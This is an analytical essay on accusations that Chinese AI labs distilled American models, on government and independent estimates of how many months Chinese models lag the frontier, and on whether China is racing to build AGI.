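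R1-Zero provides a direct test of how much copying could have contributed to R1's performance. DeepSeek built it by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's pretrained version, with no worked examples to imitate. Its score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%, according to DeepSeek's January 2025 paper. The finished R1, which did use examples, scored 79.8%. DeepSeek could therefore achieve about 55 of the 64 points gained without copying anyone's reasoning.

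V3 itself might have been trained on text from ChatGPT. DeepSeek accepts that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies adding such material on purpose. It also points out that its data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told the journal that he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs, but that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the method suggested it had no need to.

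### Kimi K3 and the charge about Fable 5

By July 2026 few people thought China incapable of building good models, but K3 still caused a shock. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported awe among developers and alarm in Washington on the day of its release. In blind comparisons, developers preferred its web design work to that of every leading American model. *Kimi K3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, noted that the model came second on one broad index and third on another. It attributed this success to a Chinese company doing good work on data, algorithms, architecture and tools, just as its American rivals do.

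Moonshot was more modest than some of its admirers. Its announcement conceded "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported. Others suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to do well on public tests. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, found its scores exceptionally strong but saw a brittleness that suggested such tuning. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

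Six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. A State Department official called it "a heist", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that open source was "not open season on American IP". Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had been trained on Fable's outputs. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models and credited its own innovations. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the charge and argued that distillation was common practice in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

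The release dates are the best argument against the charge of IP theft. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that if Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026) quotes the joke among other objections in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, and presents the global AI community as having pushed back. Earlier that day, Chow had described researchers as disagreeing in an article for the same newspaper.

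Xian's dates are incomplete. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the company first released the model on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June after the American government applied export controls, and restored access on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have had access to Fable for about 18 days before K3 came out, three of them more than a month before the release. With thousands of accounts, that is long enough to collect a useful set of answers. The joke also assumes that a distiller trains a new model from scratch, but it could use the copied answers to further train a model it had already pretrained.

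Lambert argues more carefully that fine-tuning on copied answers comes near the start of a long process, so anything Moonshot collected in June or July would have arrived after most of the work on K3 was done. Using Fable to grade K3's attempts during reinforcement learning would have been too expensive and not much help. He concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" as a teacher model, though it could help future models. Moonshot could still have used a few Fable answers to make late adjustments, but these could not have produced a model of K3's quality.

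Lambert is not a neutral observer, because he has visited Moonshot and admired its staff. Heuer warned that this kind of closeness could colour an expert's judgement. But Lambert's argument rests on dates and on how training works, and others can check both.

Officials also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Stan's *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. The Decoder identifies the chips as GB300s, from a newer generation than the ones DeepSeek used for R1. This charge deserves more attention than the one about Fable because it has some support from Interconnects, which strongly defends Moonshot's engineering. Interconnects reports hearing that Chinese laboratories have obtained meaningful computing power by skirting export controls. That is hearsay about the industry and does not show which chips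 trained K3.

### What Anthropic alleges, and what its numbers can show

Anthropic has made more specific accusations than the White House. In February 2026 it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). TechInformed puts the number of fraudulent accounts at about 24,000 and notes that none of the three companies had replied publicly. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks the total down by company. OpenAI renewed its own accusation against DeepSeek the same month.

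Tom's Hardware reported that a letter to two senators followed in June, this time about Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered Moonshot and DeepSeek again and gave much larger numbers, which 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026) summarised for Chinese investors.

| Accusation made | Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
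| February 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 for the three companies together |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | (included above) |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | More than 13 million | (included above) |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million, April to June | About 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | More than 23 million, May to July | 5,380 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July | No figure reported |

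OpenThoughts 3, a large public collection for teaching models to reason, gives a sense of how many examples fine-tuning needs. It has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, according to the RLHF Book. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February charge are an eighth as many, which fits Lambert's view that such numbers were too small to have much effect. Moonshot's 23 million are about 19 times as many as OpenThoughts 3 has, so his remark does not apply to them. If each exchange were as long as an average OpenThoughts example, they would contain about 190 billion tokens. That would be only 1.3% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, but good examples late in training influence a model far more than their share of the text suggests.

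There would be fewer training examples than exchanges, because one programming task can take dozens of exchanges and a developer would throw many of them away. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot also used some of the traffic to serve its own customers, secretly passing their requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as Kimi's nearly 300,000 times in ten days, according to Südostschweiz's *KI-Firma Anthropic wirft chinesischen Rivalen Schummelei vor* (2026). In one case a customer had uploaded surveillance footage from around Chinese army sites. At that rate, three months of forwarding would come to about 2.7 million requests, well short of the 23 million.

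If Moonshot did this, it deceived its customers, and people who judged Kimi by its app may at times have been judging Claude. The company had a possible motive because it was short of computing power. Interconnects reports that it had to stop accepting new subscribers after the launch. But forwarding cannot explain the performance of the weights Moonshot published on 27 July, because anyone can run them on machines with no connection to Anthropic.

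Account records are good evidence that someone sent questions to Claude, and an operator can often trace who was behind them. The records cannot show what happened to the answers. To establish that copying improved K3, one would want Moonshot's training records, testimony from an engineer, or a comparison, which only Moonshot could make, between K3 and a version trained without Claude's answers.

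Outsiders have to look for traces in the model. The AI Daily Brief reported that K3 briefly called itself Claude when a user asked about the weather in New York. Lambert explains that models trained on Claude's text pick up such phrases, and he treats them as a sign of copied fine-tuning data. But if Anthropic's account of forwarded requests is right, the answer may have come from Claude itself. Conversations with Claude are also common on the web, where any developer may collect them by accident. To rule out forwarding, someone would have to repeat the question many times on the downloaded weights.

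A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's word choices, would be a more systematic trace. *On the Learnability of Watermarks* (2023) found that a student model trained on watermarked text can learn to reproduce the pattern. But this means someone could also fake it, so the paper advises against using it to assign blame to a particular model. Claude has a text watermark, which Anthropic has publicly explained. If it was in use when the exchanges took place, searching for it in K3's weights would at least add to the evidence.

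Anthropic benefits commercially if people believe its charges. K3 costs much less than Fable, and American companies can download it for free. When Washington considered restricting Chinese models, 179 AI companies signed a letter opposing the idea, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign, according to Just Security. It opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones. Many of the signatories also have an interest, because they build products on Chinese models.

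Critics have also accused Anthropic of a double standard. In 2025, the company paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The settlement affects how justified Anthropic's indignation is, but not whether the fraudulent accounts existed. Although Anthropic is a competitor, its detailed and repeated counts make large-scale unauthorised use of Claude likely.

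### How much each explanation could account for

At most about 9 of the 64 points that R1 gained on the mathematics competition needed worked examples of any kind, and DeepSeek made many of those examples with its own models. Copying from OpenAI was therefore a minor cause of the reasoning ability that surprised people, though it may have contributed something to V3's general knowledge. Smuggled chips may have sped up experiments, but the training run that DeepSeek described did not require them. Engineering on hardware that DeepSeek could have bought legally explains most of R1's performance.

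Fable 5 can account for almost none of K3's ability, so the White House chose the weakest version of the accusation. Older Claude models are a more plausible source. Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot date back to February 2026, and the heavier traffic it reported in September began in May, early enough for some of Claude's answers to be used in training K3. Those answers could have improved K3's coding and tool use, which Anthropic alleges Moonshot targeted in the earlier campaign. They cannot account for the pretraining of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or for the design and training changes that Moonshot credits for an efficiency gain of about 2.5 times over its previous generation.

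Interconnects judges that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Anthropic's later figures make that judgment less certain than it looked in July, but they don't overturn it. Nobody outside Moonshot can responsibly put a percentage on the contribution.

The chips do not have a share in the same sense, because Moonshot could not have built K3 without enough computing power or with computing power alone. If Moonshot did train on banned GB300s, the export controls failed and the company's achievement on limited hardware would look smaller, but its engineers would still have had to design and train the model.

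Later releases will test the stronger claim that Kimi K3's performance came mostly from copying Claude's answers. Anthropic reports that it disrupted the operations it described. If the claim is right, Moonshot's next model should fall noticeably further behind, unless the company finds another way to get those answers.

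## Measuring how far Chinese models lag

In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from about six weeks to about ten months. One analyst estimated Kimi K3's lag at six weeks using one index and five months using another.

The most detailed estimate comes from CAISI, part of the American government. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newly released open-weight model, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented CAISI's finding as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground.

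### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI (2026) scored V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains. It compared V4 with several American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day before V4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (real bug reports) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
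| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting a tool in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
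| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, meaning their owners keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. CAISI wrote PortBench itself, and the ARC Prize Foundation owns ARC-AGI-2.

A plain average of these percentages would be misleading, because some tests are much harder than others. CAISI instead used a form of item response theory, a method from psychological testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each exam question at the same time. Here the students were 35 AI models and the questions were tasks from 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, and likewise the benchmarks within each domain. In the one-parameter version that it chose, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

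p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's (between 11 and 18 times, allowing for CAISI's margins of error). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. On a harder task that V4 solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. On an easier one that V4 solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore produces a large gap in success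 rates on hard tasks and a small one on easy tasks, and these mathematics tests have become easy for both models.

CAISI converted the score into months by finding the American model that V4 most resembled, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, about eight months before V4. CAISI also fitted a straight line to each country's leading models over time, and the American line was roughly eight months ahead.

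The statistical error in this step is small. If GPT-5 stands near 800, as CAISI's comparison implies, the American frontier rose by about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6, or about 33 points a month. At that rate, V4's 28-point margin of error is equivalent to less than a month. The frontier then rose another 260 points in under three months, so an eight-month lag meant a bigger gap in ability in April 2026 than it would have in February.

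That is the strongest argument for the claim that China was "falling behind". But when measured in months, the lag in CAISI's trend lines is fairly steady. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. A lag of eight months is therefore close to normal.

### Why DeepSeek's results implied two months

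V4's lag comes mostly from three of the nine tests. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 percentage points on CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and by five on SWE-Bench Verified. It beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and trailed by one point on the other.

None of those three tests appears in DeepSeek's technical report. DeepSeek could not have included PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, so its omission is no sign of concealment. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. CAISI's results are very different. On its scale, Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4, which means Opus's odds of solving a given task are about three times as high.

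Moonshot's choice of tests for Kimi K3 was similarly favourable. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, 24 cover vision or agents and none covers cyber skills or long documents (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). American developers also choose which results to publish. Comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims with their results on the same government tests would help show whether DeepSeek and Moonshot overstate their models' performance more than their American rivals do.

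### Whether the evaluation was fair to V4

Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, which CAISI had described only briefly when it published V4's score, so anyone who distrusts the American government has no way to check that result. But other private tests support it. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measured how long open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores on 17 benchmarks. The gap was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference.

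The analysts suspect that developers of open models let test questions slip into their training data, or tune their models to do well on familiar tests. But all three benchmarks in the analysts' "reasoning" category are private, so some of the difference may instead reflect a real weakness in that kind of reasoning.

Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. An evaluator usually has to send its questions to a closed model through the developer's own service, and the analysts warn that exposing the questions this way may have inflated closed models' scores on ARC-AGI-2. Owners of private tests also often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software can degrade performance unnoticed. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 on machines it controlled, with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It then reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a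 serious installation fault unlikely. But GPQA is a multiple-choice science test, so it cannot show that V4 performed at its best as an agent.

In response to the charge that it picked convenient tests, CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance, so V4's poor results didn't influence which benchmarks it chose. The weights are still a matter of judgement. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test, so it carried a fifth of the weight, three times as much as any one mathematics test. That weighting may suit a government worried about general ability, but a school looking for a mathematics tutor would find V4 close to the frontier.

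A more technical objection concerns CAISI's token budgets, which allowed each model one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. Output tokens count in full and input tokens count for much less, so a model that thinks at great length can run out before it finishes. V4's tokens are also cheap, so a buyer with a fixed sum to spend could let it work much longer than Opus 4.6, which might narrow the gap on tasks where persistence helps.

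All the models also ran in the same simple agent program, which lets a model reason, use a tool, read the result and repeat. Some models might do better in software that their developers built for them, but those aren't necessarily the Chinese models. A reader of the LessWrong analysis noted that the official ARC-AGI-2 scores were 85% for GPT-5.5 and about 69% for Opus 4.6, whereas CAISI measured 79% and 63%. Part of that difference comes from how CAISI averages the tasks. V4 had no official score, so nobody could tell whether its score had dropped more than the American models' scores.

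The cost comparison is the weakest part of the evaluation. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 was cheaper on five of the seven tests compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Excluding expensive American models hides most of V4's price advantage over them. When Britain's AI Security Institute later compared V4 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on tasks that both always solved, V4 cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50. The exclusions don't affect the eight-month estimate, but they make V4 look like a less attractive product than it was.

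### GLM-5.2 and the effect of changing the tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. CAISI judged that the model, released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, overall and with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. By release dates, it lagged by about six months overall and a little over four in cyber skills. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

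CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 also provide a rare measurement of how much elicitation can matter. Z.ai recommends a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. CAISI used it for the mathematics tests and reported that scores were 5–10% lower without it. With the prompt, GLM-5.2 came within 1.5 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three tests. An instruction about answer format therefore affected GLM-5.2's scores by more than the gap between the two models. An evaluator who left it out could easily have reported a clear American lead that did not exist.

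The apparent drop in the lag from eight months to six is also somewhat suspect. GLM-5.2 and V4 differed by at most about two percentage points on the seven tests outside cyber that CAISI reported for both, and V4 was slightly ahead on PortBench. Yet CAISI matched V4 to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5, although Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two months after DeepSeek released V4.

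Between the two assessments, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 was clearly better than V4 at hacking puzzles, at 39% to 32%, so some of the apparent progress was real, but the change of tests probably accounts for part of it. CAISI's promise to choose its tests in advance protects a single evaluation but doesn't guarantee that two evaluations are comparable.

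For the July report, CAISI also tested the American models' capabilities with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. This is the right choice for comparing what the models can do, but ordinary customers use them with safeguards on, so the results overstate the American lead in the cyber ability the public can use.

### Britain's measurements of cyber skills

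UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the same two Chinese models in two ways. The first used 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could solve to those that need an expert. Each model got five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4 matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

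The institute also tested the models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier when Anthropic released it. UK AISI gives these simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

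Together the results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI added that its setup "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models because it had not looked for the best settings for each one, so the true lag may be a little shorter. Both governments found GLM-5.2 roughly equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. They are close partners, but they used different sets of short tasks.

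UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but K3 gained full control of a target in none of the 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in about 20. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench two weeks earlier, an indication of how much such scores can shift. K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wide, and the agencies did not convert it into a lag in months.

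### Why other measures give different answers

Epoch AI has its own general index, which also uses item response theory and combines many more benchmarks. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used it to compare the best open-weight and closed models between January and late May 2026. They recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these trials. This test is lenient toward open models. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew from four months to six.

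Their data support an even longer estimate. The average gap was eight points, and Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, eight points equal about seven months of progress. All three figures are defensible, but a reader who sees only "4 months" from Epoch and "8 months" from CAISI will think the two organizations disagree much more than they do.

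Chinese models look stronger on a popular index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index in July 2026, behind only two American models, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026). In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculated that GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier. scaling01 put K3's lag at about six weeks on this index and between 4.4 and 5.3 months on a preliminary version of Epoch's.

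The mix of tasks explains much of this difference. By scaling01's count, agent work and short programming jobs make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese models do these tasks well, and customers pay for them. In scaling01's view, the index measures everyday usefulness. That is worth measuring, but the index is a poor guide to whether a model can do research mathematics or break into a network.

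METR, an American evaluator, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. As of spring 2026, the last Chinese model it had tested was Moonshot's Kimi K2, in November 2025, according to the same reader of the LessWrong analysis. Kimi K2 scored 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February 2025. That suggests a lag of eight or nine months on long tasks, but the result is old and METR has since revised its method.

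| Measure | Model or group | Date (2026) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five domains | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May | about 8 |
| CAISI, four domains | GLM-5.2 | July | about 6 |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | July | about 4 |
| UK AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | July | 4 to 7 |
| Edwards and Emberson, general index | Best open-weight models | January to May | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
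| Public tests in *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight models | Spring | 4 to 6 |
| Private tests in *How far behind are open models* | Best open-weight models | Spring | 8 to 10 |
| Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | June | 3.4 |
| Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch's general index, by scaling01 | Kimi K3 | July | 4.4 to 5.3 |

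The newest estimates of the lag in months come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed models on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag therefore had not disappeared across the board after the excitement over K3.

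Some of the best-known figures are percentages, which make the gap look even smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7% and described it as almost completely closed. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence calculated a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May. By October the figure was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

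A small percentage gap in scores can correspond to a long lag in time. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points and GPT-5.5 had 158.2. The gap is only 4%, but the frontier advances 14 points a year, so it takes almost six months to gain that many points. The percentage also depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If Epoch added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would shrink to 0.6% even though the models' abilities hadn't changed.

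K3's win in web design came from a popularity vote on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. It scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that people would prefer K3's page about 57% of the time. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) featured this result prominently. The win is a real achievement in web design, but it isn't enough to support the title's claim about AI as a whole.

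### Unreleased models and the next few months

Every estimate in the table is based on public release dates. American developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the gap between the laboratories may be larger than the gap between their products. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* put the gap in spring 2026 at under two months by release dates, but at about six months after allowing for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company's staff had been using since February. Release dates are the right measure for someone choosing a product, but not for a government that wants to know which country's researchers are ahead.

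The lags above all measure how old an American model K3 matches, not how long China will take to match today's best American model. To estimate the latter, scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch's index and predicted that Chinese models would reach the estimated level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. For Moonshot and Z.ai individually, the predicted date was late December 2026. These dates are soon enough to provide a good test of the method.

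Expert opinion on the lag shifted considerably after Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* cut its estimate from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at no less than four months and most likely six, and remarked that "the months are denser now". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went furthest in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. K3's results on cyber and mathematics tests suggest that he overrated the model. On Epoch's FrontierMath test, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

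### A Chinese gap or an open-weight gap

Most of these comparisons set Chinese open-weight models against American closed ones, so they alone can't show whether the gap reflects nationality or openness. Since mid-2024 the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese, so the gap between Chinese and American models has become almost the same measurement as the gap between open and closed ones. Including American open-weight models and Chinese closed models in the comparisons helps separate the two.

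OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, two days before its closed model GPT-5. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0, a difference of about eight months of progress. A lag of eight months behind the closed frontier is therefore not unique to China. This doesn't show that openness itself makes a model weaker, since gpt-oss-120b is fairly small and OpenAI had little reason to give away its best work.

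gpt-oss did not do especially well against its Chinese contemporaries. CAISI found that it trailed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on seven of eight tests, though Moonshot had three more months to work on its model. DeepSeek's V3.1 is a fairer comparison because it came out in the same month as gpt-oss. It beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests and lost on the two cyber tests.

Closed Chinese models do not do noticeably better than open ones. Alibaba does not publish the weights of Qwen 3.6 Max. A preview version, released the same day as the open Kimi K2.6, scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, slightly below K2.6's 151.6. If Chinese developers lagged because they publish their weights, their closed models should have scored closer to GPT-5.5's 158.2.

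Computing power fits the pattern better. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained gpt-oss with 4.9 × 10²⁴. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about 11 times the figure for Kimi. The open-weight models from both countries used similar amounts of computing power, and both ended up well behind a closed model that apparently used far more. This is too small a sample to prove that computing power is the cause, and American companies may also have better data and more feedback from paying customers.

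The American lead belongs mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. scaling01 found Google already behind the leading Chinese developers on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. European developers also trailed Chinese ones. The French company Mistral released its closed model Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and Epoch AI scored it at 134.9, below the 139.3 of DeepSeek's R1, which came out four months earlier.

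## Whether China is racing to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. Many people in Washington and Silicon Valley assume that the Chinese government and Chinese companies are racing the United States to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts how Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argue that democracies need to build AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, treats the race as given and predicts that it will intensify.

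Building AGI first would matter so much because it could give the winner what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", which a Lowy Institute article explains as a technological lead big enough for "complete world domination". If an AI could improve itself, a lead of a few weeks might become one that nobody could close. According to Transformer, this reasoning was part of the case for the Biden administration's controls on chip exports to China.

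The assumption that China is racing to build AGI combines three claims: that Chinese founders want AGI, that the Chinese government has made it a goal, and that China is committing the money and chips such a goal would require. The founders' ambition is well documented. The evidence for a state goal is weak, and American chip controls make the spending hard to interpret.

### What the founders want

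DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI", using the English acronym. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) reports that Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after his mission to reach AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 between a believer in the race and a sceptic, quotes Yang calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". It also quotes Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, on planning for AGI with an "aim to lead the world". Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said on a podcast around the beginning of 2026 that the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is.

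Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has gone furthest. In early 2025 he called AGI the company's ultimate goal and gave a commercial reason: wages make up half of the world's GDP, so a machine that could do most human work would create the largest industry on earth. That autumn he gave a 25-minute talk in which he treated AGI as a certainty and looked beyond it to a superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement". This is close to the American idea of AGI, so the view that Chinese thinking favours machines that learn from the physical world does not fit everyone. (Alibaba also rents out computing power, and a forecast of superintelligence helps to sell it. The same caution applies to American executives who are raising money for data centres.)

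Other Chinese executives are less enthusiastic about AGI. Baidu's Robin Li has said that the most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there. Even the enthusiasts rarely give short timelines. A senior DeepSeek researcher warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years, whereas Amodei said in January 2026 that something equivalent to AGI could arrive in one or two years.

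Chinese researchers also seem less worried about coming second. At an AGI conference at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued that Chinese teams can quickly copy a technical path once someone has shown it works. Researchers who believe this have less reason to hurry. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) describes a similar attitude at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Chinese laboratories there defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several.

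### What Beijing has set as a target

China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It mentions AGI only once, in passing, in a line about mathematical models and theories, though many Americans took the plan as the start of the race. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that the "megaproject" announced in that period came to about $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects.

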